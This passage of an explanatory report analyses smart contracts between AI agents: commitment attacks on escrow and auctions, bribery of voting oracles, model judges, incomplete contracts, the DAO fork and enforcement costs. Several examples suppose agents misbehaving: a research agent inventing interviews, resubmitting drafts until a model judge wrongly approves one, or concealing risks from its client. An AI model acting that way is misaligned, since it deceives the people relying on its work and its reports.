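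An agent in a market full of interacting contracts therefore cannot count on finding its best reply, or assume that the others have found theirs. But the result concerns the worst case. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for two contracts in a game where all moves are visible. It lists the outcomes the first player can bring about, including any that the other player prefers to an outcome the first player can impose. In the sale, a price of 90 is on the seller's list because it gives the buyer a gain of 10 euros, and the seller can otherwise leave the buyer with no gain. They conjecture that three contracts make the problem NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution is easy to check but may be very hard to find. With hidden moves and three players, a single contract is enough to make it NP-complete.

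### Stackelberg resilience in two escrow contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when all players can deploy contracts, whatever order the contracts come in. They require this for every order because the blockchain, not the players, determines whose contract comes first. The dataset sale is not resilient. A game is resilient if its equilibrium is everyone's favourite outcome, because then nobody can gain from a threat. They also prove that a game that is vulnerable when some players have contracts remains vulnerable when more players get them.

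They tested two escrow contracts, one from Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari and one from Schwartzbach, and found that only Schwartzbach's is resilient. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's design, the buyer loses its deposit if it complains about a file that turns out to be the right one. Suppose the file is worth 100 euros to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The seller deploys a contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer commits to complaining about the right one. If the buyer commits, it pays for the file, loses its deposit and gains 20 euros overall. If it refuses, it gets a refund and gains nothing. So it commits, although an honest trade would have earned it 40.

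The seller makes no money from this attack, since it receives the price and its own deposit either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a player indifferent between two outcomes picks the one that is worse for others. Their model does not let the seller demand a side payment, which would give the seller a financial motive. The version above works only if the buyer's gain from the trade exceeds the deposit. In the full contract, the seller can instead threaten to send garbage, which would destroy the payment and both deposits. This threat works for a deposit of any size.

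The attack also works only if the buyer can deploy contracts. The seller sends the file before the buyer decides whether to complain, so the seller can make delivery depend on that decision only if the buyer can commit to it in advance. Both escrow designs are safe when only one party has a contract. An agent's ability to make commitments can therefore expose it to demands for commitments that harm it.

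Schwartzbach's design withstands the attack because its arbiter sometimes makes mistakes. An honest seller might lose the price and its wager to a false complaint, so it does not want to provoke one. The threat of not delivering is also weaker, because the buyer can complain and will probably win. The same limits on the wager that make honest trading profitable also ensure that the design withstands the attack.

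### Auctions and transaction fees

Bidders can use contracts to collude against an auctioneer, as Landis and Schwartzbach show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical items, and value it at 60, 80 and 100 euros respectively. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. If the bidders know one another's values, the 80-euro and 100-euro bidders each bid just over 60, which the 60-euro bidder will not match.

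The third bidder now deploys a contract that bids two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent, and just over 60 euros otherwise. If they comply, the third bidder wins one item and the others have an equal chance of winning the second. The table gives each bidder's expected gain, ignoring the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | All comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder with a value of 60** | 0 | 30 |
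| **Bidder with a value of 80** | 20 | 40 |
| **Bidder with a value of 100** | 40 | 100 |
| **Auctioneer's revenue** | 120 | 0 |

Every bidder gains by complying, and the auctioneer loses nearly all its revenue. The third bidder also risks little, because if the others ignore the threat, it bids as it would have anyway. But the threat works only if the bidders' values are fairly close together. If the lowest value were 30, the second bidder would gain 50 in an ordinary auction and only 40 on average by complying, so it would refuse.

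In larger auctions, the leader can persuade a few bidders with unusually high values to cooperate by promising them items outside the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach find that if values are drawn uniformly from a range, the attack works with high probability as long as the bidders outnumber the items by less than 53%. It also works when the winners pay the highest losing bid instead of their own bids.

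Blockchains often run similar auctions for space in the next batch of transactions. Under EIP-1559, Ethereum's fee mechanism, each user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and may add a tip for the operator who assembles the batch. The attack would eliminate most of the tips but not the base fee. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, a post explaining their work, Landis and Schwartzbach also describe an attack by the operators. The next operator in line threatens to offer users better terms than later operators unless those operators commit to excluding certain users' transactions. Users who can't wait for a later batch then have to pay the next operator more.

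Landis and Schwartzbach did not think such attacks were feasible when they wrote the post. An Ethereum user had to specify a tip in advance and could not make it depend on another contract, and one contract could not easily inspect another. But an attacker does not need to work out how another contract will behave, because the attacker can demand one exact contract and identify it by its hash. Landis and Schwartzbach fear that the problem has no general solution if platforms add the missing features.

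### A bribe that need never be paid

An attacker can also exploit a contract's incentives by promising payments. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack devised by Andrew Miller against SchellingCoin, a proposed oracle that asks many people to vote on a fact and rewards those who vote with the majority. Voters who expect the others to tell the truth have an incentive to do the same.

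The forum discussion *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* includes a version of the attack with 99 voters. Voting with the majority earns 10 points. If the majority votes for a false answer, the attacker takes 1 point from every voter. The attacker deploys a contract that pays 11 points to each person who voted for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
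|---|---|---|
| **Vote for the true answer** | 10 | −1 |
| **Vote for the false answer, no bribe** | 0 | 9 |
| **Vote for the false answer, with the bribe** | 11 | 9 |

With the bribe, voting for the false answer pays more whichever side wins. If everyone therefore votes for it, the false answer wins, so the attacker owes no bribe and collects 99 points. In the attack's name, P is the oracle's ordinary reward and epsilon is the small amount by which the bribe exceeds it.

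Participants in the discussion objected that the table ignores how a voter's own choice affects the result. If the other 98 votes split evenly, a vote for the truth earns 10 points and a vote for the false answer earns 9. A split of 50 to 49 in favour of the truth is therefore an equilibrium. Buterin replied that such a fine balance could not survive in a large group in which some people are confused, slow or irrational. The payoffs support his reply, because voting for the truth is the better choice only if a voter thinks its own vote is more than 50% likely to be decisive.

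But Buterin agreed that voters who all reasoned alike and knew it could defeat the attack. Each could vote for the false answer with a probability slightly below one half, or put 49% of its voting weight on the false answer and 51% on the true one. With many voters, the true answer would usually win, and the attacker would have to pay. This is predictor-dependent reasoning, and it fails if too few voters follow it.

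The attack is free only if it succeeds. To make the promise credible, the attacker has to lock up 539 points, enough to pay up to 49 losing voters, to gain 99. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that a rival can offer a bribe for the other answer, and that some people will vote honestly anyway or never hear of the offers. The original attacker may then owe a bribe to everyone who voted its way.

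### Racing to commit first

In the dataset sale, the buyer can protect itself by committing before the seller does. If it deploys a contract that can only offer 30 euros, the seller gains nothing by committing to refuse that price, so it accepts and the buyer keeps 70 euros. Folk theorems allow many ways of dividing the gains from cooperation, and here the first party to make a visible commitment chooses the division.

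If both deploy their contracts before seeing the other's, the buyer can only offer 30, the seller refuses it, and the 80 euros are lost. Let *p* be the probability that the buyer has already bound itself without the seller knowing. Committing is worth 70(1 − *p*) to the seller, and not committing is worth 10, so the seller should still commit unless *p* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. The buyer gains from its own contract only if the seller sees it before committing, so both have a reason to commit quickly.

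*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) illustrates the order of commitments with the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate after a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if they call for retaliation. Britain must then either order retaliation and be attacked, or forbid it and be left undefended. If Britain committed first, it could renounce retaliation if its enemies did the same, and threaten a pre-emptive attack if they did not.

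A third party can sometimes make a threat ineffective by committing before the player who makes it. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a game in which player 1 threatens player 2 with an outcome that depends on player 3's last move. If player 3 commits first to making that outcome tolerable for player 2, player 2 will not give in, so player 1 does not make the threat. If player 3 commits last, the threat works, because player 3 would by then lose by keeping such a commitment and player 2 knows that it will not make one.

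Committing first helps only if others see the commitment. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. A public blockchain removes that noise for anyone who looks. But if the buyer's software never reads sellers' contracts and always offers 30 euros, a seller that commits to refusing 30 loses the sale. A known policy of ignoring threats is itself an early commitment, and it also leads to lost sales when a seller has already committed to refusing the buyer's offer.

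### Defences and what they require

A designer can check a contract for Stackelberg attacks before releasing it. If the contract has two players who see every move, the designer can run Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's algorithm twice, once with each player committing first. The designer must know all the moves and payoffs, including any that arise outside the contract. Landis and Schwartzbach give no general method for making a vulnerable contract resilient.

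A platform could instead prevent contracts from responding to one another, which would stop the auction attack but also rule out the conditional commitments that let agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An auctioneer that can undermine the bidders' commitments can also stop the attack, but blockchains are meant to prevent any one party from having that power over contracts.

A third approach is to make attacks costly even when they succeed. The Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) gives the example of blockchains whose operators post deposits. If an operator signs two conflicting records, the signatures prove it, and the protocol can destroy the deposit whichever record prevails. This defence needs evidence of misconduct that does not depend on who wins. A SchellingCoin vote provides no such evidence, because the majority's answer is the only test of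 who told the truth.

*On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) presents a protocol that addresses extortion between two players who hold power over each other's deposits. The contract publicly draws a recommended pair of moves that leads to an efficient outcome. The players then make their moves, which the contract need not observe. Each player tells the contract whether the other followed the recommendation, and the contract destroys the deposit of any player reported for a breach. If the contract recommends mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each deposit is 3 points, one more than the difference between the highest possible payoff (5) and the recommended payoff (3).

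The final step lets a player demand money in return for a favourable report. The demand alone is not very credible, because the extortionist could take the money and still file a bad report. The extortionist can solve this problem with a side contract. To demand 1 coin, it might lock up 2 coins that it recovers only if it reports favourably after being paid or unfavourably after being refused.

But those 2 coins stay locked until the victim decides whether to pay, so the victim can make a counter-demand of up to 2 coins and back it with its own side contract. Hubáček and Yeo show that if the victim has at least as much money as the extortionist, it can match every further threat until the extortionist runs out of money. An extortionist with more money can succeed. If it has 6 coins and the victim has 5, it could demand almost 3, unless a lawsuit would cost the victim less than that.

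The protocol is therefore safe from this kind of extortion when every recommended outcome gives both players equal payoffs, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. The guarantee does not cover a plan that sometimes lets one player defect while the other cooperates. The proof also assumes that the game is played once and that both players start with only their deposits, so a hidden reserve in another account could restore the extortionist's advantage. The wider analysis relies on verified identities and a working court, because a public side contract is useful evidence only if the victim can identify who deployed it. Agents that can open new accounts at will do not meet the identity requirement.

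The two reports must also arrive simultaneously, or the second player could exploit the first one's answer. Hubáček and Yeo propose encrypting the reports with time-lock puzzles, which take at least a set amount of computation to solve. Even then, a player's report affects only the other's deposit, so a player that cares only about money has no reason within a single game to report truthfully. Hubáček and Yeo expect reputation to give players a reason to do so.

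## What contracts cannot express or foresee

In Hubáček and Yeo's protocol, the players report on each other because the contract does not observe their moves. Contracts for paid work have the same problem, and often two others. Suppose a seed company's agent, the client, hires a research agent to telephone 200 farmers and write a thorough report on whether a new seed raises yields. A smart contract holds the 1,000-euro fee and a 700-euro deposit from the research agent, and destroys the deposit if the research agent does not finish the job.

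The contract can verify that 200 interview records arrived before the deadline, but not whether the agent made the calls or invented the answers. Its drafters also cannot turn "thorough" into a rule that a program can apply, since two careful readers of the whole report might disagree about whether it is thorough. Perhaps nobody foresaw that a regulator would withdraw the seed from sale after 50 calls, leaving the client with no use for the report.

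### Oracles and the trust they bring back

An oracle could give the contract evidence about the calls by passing on the telephone company's signed records. The signature would authenticate the records, but Caldarelli (2025) explains in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that no cryptographic proof can show that data was true to begin with. Blockchain researchers call this need to trust an outside source the oracle problem. Even true records would not show whether the agent asked about the seed.

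*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) points out that an oracle's reports bypass the process by which a blockchain's computers agree on everything else. The paper distinguishes data that is wrong at its source from an oracle that malfunctions or colludes. If a telephone company's records are faulty, replacing the oracle that passes them on will not correct them.

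Spot checks reduce the dependence on one source. If the research agent invented 40 of its 200 interviews, a checker who called ten of the farmers at random would have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one the agent never called. At 3 euros a call, the agent would have saved 120 euros but run about a 90% risk of losing its fee.

The checkers also need a reason to do the checking. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) calls it "freeloading" when oracle operators copy one another's answers without checking anything. *Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) proposes paying reporters for answers that are consistent with their peers', and argues that this can elicit the truth from self-interested reporters even when they have outside incentives to lie. The P + epsilon attack shows how a bribe can exploit rewards for agreement, so the payments have to withstand whatever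 a briber might offer.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events through smart contracts, settles disputed bets with an oracle called UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how it works. Someone posts a bond and proposes an answer, which stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period, between two hours and two days long. If the answer is challenged, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it. Their votes are weighted by how many tokens they hold, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. The design assumes that buying control of the vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it.

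A May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, available in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest accounts cast over half the votes in most Polymarket disputes. In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that in March 2025 one participant used a quarter of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract questionably. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

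The foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. One voter who bet on the disputes he judged argued that people without a stake spent five minutes at most on a question. If he is right, excluding voters with a stake would exclude those who do the most research.

### Experts, arbitrators and model judges

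Some disputes remain even when everyone knows the facts. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Crypto Valley Journal describes a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June, and bettors disagreed about whether the sale or its confirmation had to meet the deadline.

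The research contract can name a person, panel or model to judge whether the work is "thorough", like the expert that rates hotels in the travel contract from Ciliberto and colleagues. Naming the judge in advance stops either party from looking for a more favourable one later, but the contract then applies the judge's decision even when it is wrong.

Kota measured how often models make such mistakes, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions that the betting exchange Kalshi had already settled. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) received the same search results. The best model answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence scored 83.4%. Voting added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate reduced the score to about 76%, because models with correct answers often switched to a wrong answer that another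 model had given confidently.

All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota therefore proposes that models settle such questions and leave the rest to people. In this test, the models would have settled about 560 questions, about 12 of them wrongly. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than these three and may well do better. Kota measured accuracy by comparing the models' answers with Kalshi's rulings, but no such record exists for whether a research report is thorough.

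Deposits can compensate for some random errors. If an arbiter errs 17% of the time, roughly the rate of Kota's weighted vote, the wager in Schwartzbach's escrow contract can range from about 205 to 4,880 euros for a 1,000-euro job. On questions about companies and cryptocurrencies, the models were right less than 67% of the time. An error rate of 33% narrows the range to about 490 to 2,030 euros.

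Errors that a party can bring about deliberately are harder to deal with. If the research agent can run the appointed model itself, it can test many drafts and submit one that passes. Suppose the model wrongly approves 5% of poor reports and its errors on different drafts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 poor drafts passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A neutral party could instead write the judging instructions, publish only their hash at signing, and reveal them after the research agent submits its report. The client and the agent would then have to accept criteria they had not read.

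An appeal period gives people time to correct a wrong verdict before the contract pays out, but it also makes honest researchers wait longer for their money, and the final judge can still be wrong.

Paying only for what the parties can measure could remove the need for judges, but it can also draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses this finding from economics. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, for example, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Paying the research agent 5 euros per completed call would likewise encourage 200 hurried calls. It can therefore be better to leave out a term even when the contract could easily enforce it.

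### Why contracts are incomplete

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, argue that parties often cannot describe circumstances in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that the parties may not think of a circumstance, may decide that a clause about it would cost more to draft than it is worth, or may deliberately leave a question open until they know more. They also note that a party may keep quiet about a risk. For example, if the research agent expects its telephone provider to close, it may not propose a clause about this, because the client would then offer less.

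Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to reward functions, the rules used to score an AI system's behaviour during training. In an example from earlier AI safety research, a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in its path, and the robot ignores it because the reward function does not cover vases. A person whose contract paid only for moving boxes would walk around the vase, expecting to lose money, reputation or self-respect by breaking it. Law and custom add implied terms to the person's contract, including one against causing such damage.

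A smart contract applies only the terms in its code. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the agreement to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. But if the grower had placed a deposit in a smart contract with no clause about hurricanes, the grower would still lose the deposit.

Programmers could not solve the problem by copying a community's norms into the code, because norms vary too much with circumstances. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that an AI system would need a way to consult human norms and institutions about each case, as the person carrying boxes does.

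### A contract that both parties regret

When the regulator withdraws the seed, the research agent still has 150 calls to make, which would cost 450 euros. The report is now worthless. If the agent finishes anyway, the contract pays it 1,000 euros and returns its deposit. If it stops, the client gets the fee back and the contract destroys the 700-euro deposit. The table shows what each party gains or loses from this point on, in euros.

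| | Client | Research agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent finishes** | −1,000 | 550 | −450 |
| **Agent stops** | 0 | −700 | −700 |
| **Both cancel, and client pays 775** | −775 | 775 | 0 |

The agent finishes, because gaining 550 euros is better than losing 700. Both parties would rather cancel for any payment between 550 and 1,000 euros, but the code has no cancellation clause, so they cannot release the money even if they agree to. The client would not gain by paying the agent to stop either, because the agent would want at least 1,250 euros to cover its lost deposit and the 550 euros it could earn by finishing, and the client loses only 1,000 if the agent finishes.

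If the contract paid forfeited deposits to the client instead of destroying them, the agent and the client could get around it with a second contract, under which the agent would stop and the client would return the 700 euros and pay another 775.

### Renegotiation, exit clauses and upgrade keys

A clause that lets the parties cancel or change the contract together would prevent the wasted calls, but it would also weaken any penalty that both would rather avoid. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the contract destroys a defector's deposit, the deposit must exceed 2 points to deter defection. But if the players can change the contract after one of them defects, they may agree to split the deposit equally, since destroying it benefits neither. The defector then loses only half, so the deposit must exceed 4 points. If the defector can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, it may keep nearly all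 of the deposit. Moore and Hart find that the parties' freedom to replace their contract severely limits the revisions they can usefully build into it.

The original terms also affect the price of a new agreement. The research agent will not accept less than 550 euros to cancel because it can earn that much by finishing. A party whose consent is necessary can also withhold it until it is offered most of the gain from a useful change. If an added question is worth 500 euros to the client and would cost the agent 20 euros to ask, the agent can demand almost 500 euros.

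An exit clause lets one party leave at a set price without the other's consent. Suppose the client can cancel at any time by paying 400 euros plus 3 euros for every call already made. After 50 calls it would pay 550 euros, exactly what the agent could still earn by finishing. The client would then cancel only if the finished report were worth less to it than the 450 euros the remaining calls would cost. The clause covers the seed's withdrawal even if nobody foresaw it, but the contract again requires evidence of how many calls the agent has made.

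The exit price determines how strong the commitment is. In the prisoner's dilemma, a right to defect for a fee works like a deposit of the same size, so the fee would also have to exceed 2 points.

An upgrade key lets its holder replace a contract's code. The holder can correct mistakes that the parties did not foresee, but can also rewrite the terms in its own favour. The parties can limit this risk by requiring several people to approve a change, or by delaying it so that anyone who objects can withdraw first. However, if parties can withdraw freely during the delay, one that regrets its commitment can use the delay to abandon it.

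Economists use the term "residual control right" for the right to decide what a contract leaves open. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart argues that it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold all these rights and sometimes for several owners to share them. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the theory implies that control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the joint result. If the report depends mainly on the research agent's preparation, the agent should control the research plan. A key that also let it change its own fee would give it far more power than that argument supports.

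Polymarket is replacing contracts that date from 2019, but the new code will apply only to new bets, tentatively from 2 November 2026, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This approach lets a platform correct its design without changing the terms that existing bettors accepted, but it cannot fix mistakes in old contracts.

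People may also want to override what their agents have agreed to. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent which misunderstands its user could commit funds to a project the user does not support. They propose "oversight layers", which flag questionable actions and let a person reject them, although people may ignore the warnings if they get too many. Rejecting a contract before the money goes into escrow does not harm the other party, but if the client's owner could recall the fee after the research agent had made its calls, the escrow would no longer protect that agent.

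### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Members would vote on which projects to fund, and those who disagreed could split off with their share. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

The code for leaving mistakenly sent out a departing member's ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. If the recipient was itself a contract, the payment triggered that contract's code, which could request the same money again before the balance was reduced. The contract ran exactly as written when an attacker used this loop on 17 June 2016 to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

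Nobody held a key that could replace the code. But the fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about a rescue. Supporters of the rescue said investors had never meant to agree to such a withdrawal. Opponents replied that contracts would offer little assurance if users could reverse results they disliked. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the code made the withdrawal legitimate.

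On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Programmers call such a change a hard fork, because the blockchain splits in two if some operators reject it. A minority rejected it and continued the original blockchain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

The parties to a smart contract cannot change its rules alone, but enough of the people who run and use the blockchain can. A counterparty that relies on the contract therefore also relies on them not to intervene. They are unlikely to do so for a 1,000-euro research job. The DAO, which they did rescue, held roughly a seventh of all ether, and even large losses have not always led to a rescue. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code shared by many of the company Parity's digital wallets, which froze more than 500,000 ether. Ethereum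 did not adopt a fork to recover it.

### Could capable agents write complete contracts?

Many of these failures may reflect the limits of human drafters. A capable agent could study thousands of earlier contracts, add a clause about products that regulators withdraw, and test code like the DAO's before anyone paid in. It would probably overlook less and draft more cheaply. It could also use exit clauses to cover events it had not thought of.

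A better-drafted contract still needs evidence that a telephone call took place. Each additional clause may need its own evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that complexity can increase the risk of disputes and wrong rulings. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes complete contracts as infeasible for AI systems because real applications have too many possible outcomes to specify. Thirty independent yes-or-no events have over a billion combinations. A general rule can cover many of them, but someone has to decide how it applies. More capable agents may also be better at concealing risks during negotiations and at finding gaps in contracts that others wrote.

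The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more fundamental objection to the theory of incomplete contracts. Parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee what each could gain or lose. They can then agree that both will later report what happened, with payments that make lying unprofitable. According to the economics site VoxEU, this argument led Hart to change his research programme.

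Such procedures can depend on penalties that both parties would later prefer to cancel. Courts usually let parties do this by agreement. A smart contract with no cancellation clause might therefore make the penalties more credible, but it would also impose them after an honest mistake.

Agents could instead let another program, such as the central arbitrator in Leskelä's taxonomy, decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Several agents could build the arbitrator together so that none could secretly bias it. But Leskelä doubts that it could always judge their intentions, since humans cannot predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its much smaller brain. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents became more capable.

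Filling a gap in the research contract would be much easier than inferring another agent's intentions. A program could cancel the remaining calls and pay the agent 550 euros, leaving the client 450 euros better off and the agent no worse off. But if the program may depart from the written terms whenever circumstances change, it acts as another judge. Each party then has to predict the program's decisions before signing, and a dishonest party has a reason to manipulate the evidence the program receives.

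## What enforcement costs and when it fails

Even a contract that needs no judge costs something to enforce. The parties pay the blockchain to run the program, leave money idle until the contract ends, and risk losing that money through an error. They may also wait for payment, pay for cryptographic proofs and reveal their plans to competitors. For each party, let

- *g* be its gain from the deal, compared with its best alternative;
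- *c* be its share of the fees and computing costs;
- *d* be the money it locks up, including any price it pays in advance;
- *r* be the yearly interest rate the money could earn elsewhere;
- *t* be the contract's length in years;
- *f* be the probability that it loses the money without breaking the terms.

Signing is worthwhile only if

*g* > *c* + *drt* + *fd*.

Both parties have to meet this condition, although one that gains a lot can compensate the other through the price. The condition limits the deposit to (*g* − *c*)/(*rt* + *f*), while the need to deter a breach sets a minimum. Suppose a provider would gain $40,000 from a job, interest is 5% a year and *f* is 1%. Ignoring fees, it could post a deposit of up to about $1.14 million for half a year, but only $250,000 for three years. If deterring a breach takes a deposit of $300,000, only the half-year contract is workable.

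### Fees in 2026

Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and users pay for each unit in ether. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, gives the cost of common operations at April's average gas price, with ether at about $2,350.

| Operation | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Send ether** | 21,000 | 2.5 cents |
| **Let a contract take tokens from an account** | 46,000 | 5.4 cents |
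| **Send tokens** | 65,000 | 7.6 cents |
| **Publish a token contract** | 1,200,000 | $1.41 |

Layer-2 networks are cheaper to use than Ethereum itself. They process transactions separately and post compressed records of them to Ethereum. *Are Ethereum L2 fees getting cheaper over time?* (Seidl, 2026) reports that the median layer-2 fee fell from 20 cents in February 2024 to 0.11 cents in September 2026. Seidl's company has received grants from layer-2 projects, but independent figures show a similar fall. *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ambrosia and Mizrach, 2026) found that average fees on the three busiest layer-2 networks fell from 18 cents in early 2024 to 0.15 cents in early 2026. Ethereum's own median fee fell from $3.79 to 1.2 cents over the same period.

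Fees still rise with demand. An agent that has to answer a complaint before a deadline can't wait for them to fall, so it may have to pay far more than the median fee.

### A one-cent translation

Suppose an agent pays 1 cent to have a sentence translated. The translation is worth 1.2 cents to the buyer and costs the seller 0.8 cents to produce, so the trade creates a gain of 0.4 cents. Escrow needs at least three operations: the buyer authorizes the contract to take the money, the contract collects it, and the contract pays the seller. On Ethereum itself, these would cost about 20.6 cents, over 50 times the gain.

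At September's median layer-2 fee, the three operations would cost 0.33 cents and leave the parties 0.07 cents to share. But at the median fee a year earlier, 0.17 cents per operation, they would have cost 0.51 cents and made the trade unprofitable. Interest on 1 cent for a few seconds is negligible.

Prepaid sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol avoid most of these fees. If the buyer deposits $10 for 1,000 translations, the three operations cost about 0.02 cents per translation, even on Ethereum itself. A buyer that receives nothing can stop signing vouchers after losing 1 cent. The threat of ending the relationship can therefore replace escrow for each payment when payments are very small and repeated.

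### A million-dollar contract

Suppose a company's agent buys six months of computing capacity for $1 million. The client puts the full price in escrow, and the provider adds a deposit of $300,000. Assume a 5% interest rate, a 0.1% chance that the client loses its money to a fault, and a 1% chance that the provider wrongly loses its deposit. If publishing the escrow contract costs as much as publishing a token contract, all the transactions cost about $1.80 in total.

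| | Client | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Money locked** | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| **Share of fees** | about $1 | about $1 |
| **Lost interest** | $25,000 | $7,500 |
| **Expected wrongful loss** | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| **Gain needed to break even** | about $26,000 | about $10,500 |

Even if gas became 40 times as expensive, the fees would be only about $73. The parties can save much more by locking less money. If they divide the work into six monthly stages, the client needs only a sixth of the price in escrow at a time, and its lost interest falls to about $4,200. The provider's deposit can also be smaller if it has less to gain from a breach. Staging works for computing capacity, which the client can use month by month, but not for a project that is worthless until it is finished.

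A deposit can also lose value. If the provider deposits $300,000 worth of ether and its price falls by 30%, the remaining $210,000 may no longer deter a breach. Many contracts therefore use stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars, but the parties then have to rely on the company or program that maintains it.

### Waiting for settlement

Ambrosia and Mizrach cite a 2024 study in which a smart-contract transaction took about two seconds to become final on Arbitrum, a layer-2 network. Allowing time for disputes adds a much longer delay. If a contract gives parties two days to challenge a result, as UMA's oracle can, $1 million in escrow earns about $270 less interest.

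When a contract delays returning a deposit, an agent with little capital can lose work as well as interest. Suppose an agent has only $500, and each job takes an hour and requires a $500 deposit. If the contract returns the deposit as soon as the job ends, the agent can finish 49 jobs in 49 hours. If the contract holds the deposit for another two days, the agent can finish only one job in that time.

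Volume could also cause delays. In early 2026, Ambrosia and Mizrach counted an average of about 26 transactions a second on Ethereum and 227 on its layer-2 networks. A million agents that each made one payment a minute would generate almost 17,000 a second. The networks can handle more than these averages, but agents that trade constantly would still need to combine payments.

### Proofs and fixed points

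The computation needed for a proof can cost more than the transaction that depends on it. If proving an answer cost 249 times as much as generating it, in line with the smallest slowdown Xia and colleagues measured for zkLLM, proving a 1-cent answer would cost about $2.50. That might be worthwhile for a million-dollar contract, but not for a translation. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported an overhead of only 10 to 20 times, but for much smaller models such as GPT-2.

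Each step in a contract's search for a fixed point costs gas. For the ten investors with 26 billion possible combinations, checking every one would cost about $3 million at April's prices, even if each check used only 100 units of gas. Ethereum also limits a transaction to about 16.8 million units, enough to check about 168,000 combinations at that rate.

The players could instead find a fixed point on their own computers and submit it to the contract, which would only need to run each of the ten rules once to check it. But if several fixed points exist, the first player to submit could choose the one it prefers, so the contract would also need a selection rule and evidence that the submitted point satisfies that rule.

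### What a public contract reveals

Anyone can read a contract on a public blockchain. If the computing client escrows $1 million, competitors may learn how much capacity it is buying and when, and other suppliers may raise their prices. An agent whose contract states the highest price it will pay also reveals its bargaining position.

Agents whose commitments depend on their software face a larger loss of privacy. Sun and colleagues note that some learning methods require an agent to know its opponent's parameters. An agent that won't publish its parameters could show them to a mediator, who would confirm to others that the agent uses them. But the mediator could take a bribe to lie, and no single agent would have evidence of it. If agents therefore go back to guessing how their opponents will behave, they may lose some of the gains from cooperation. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the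 mediator, but they are slow to produce, and such privacy tools can limit what a contract can express.

### Profiting from the order of transactions

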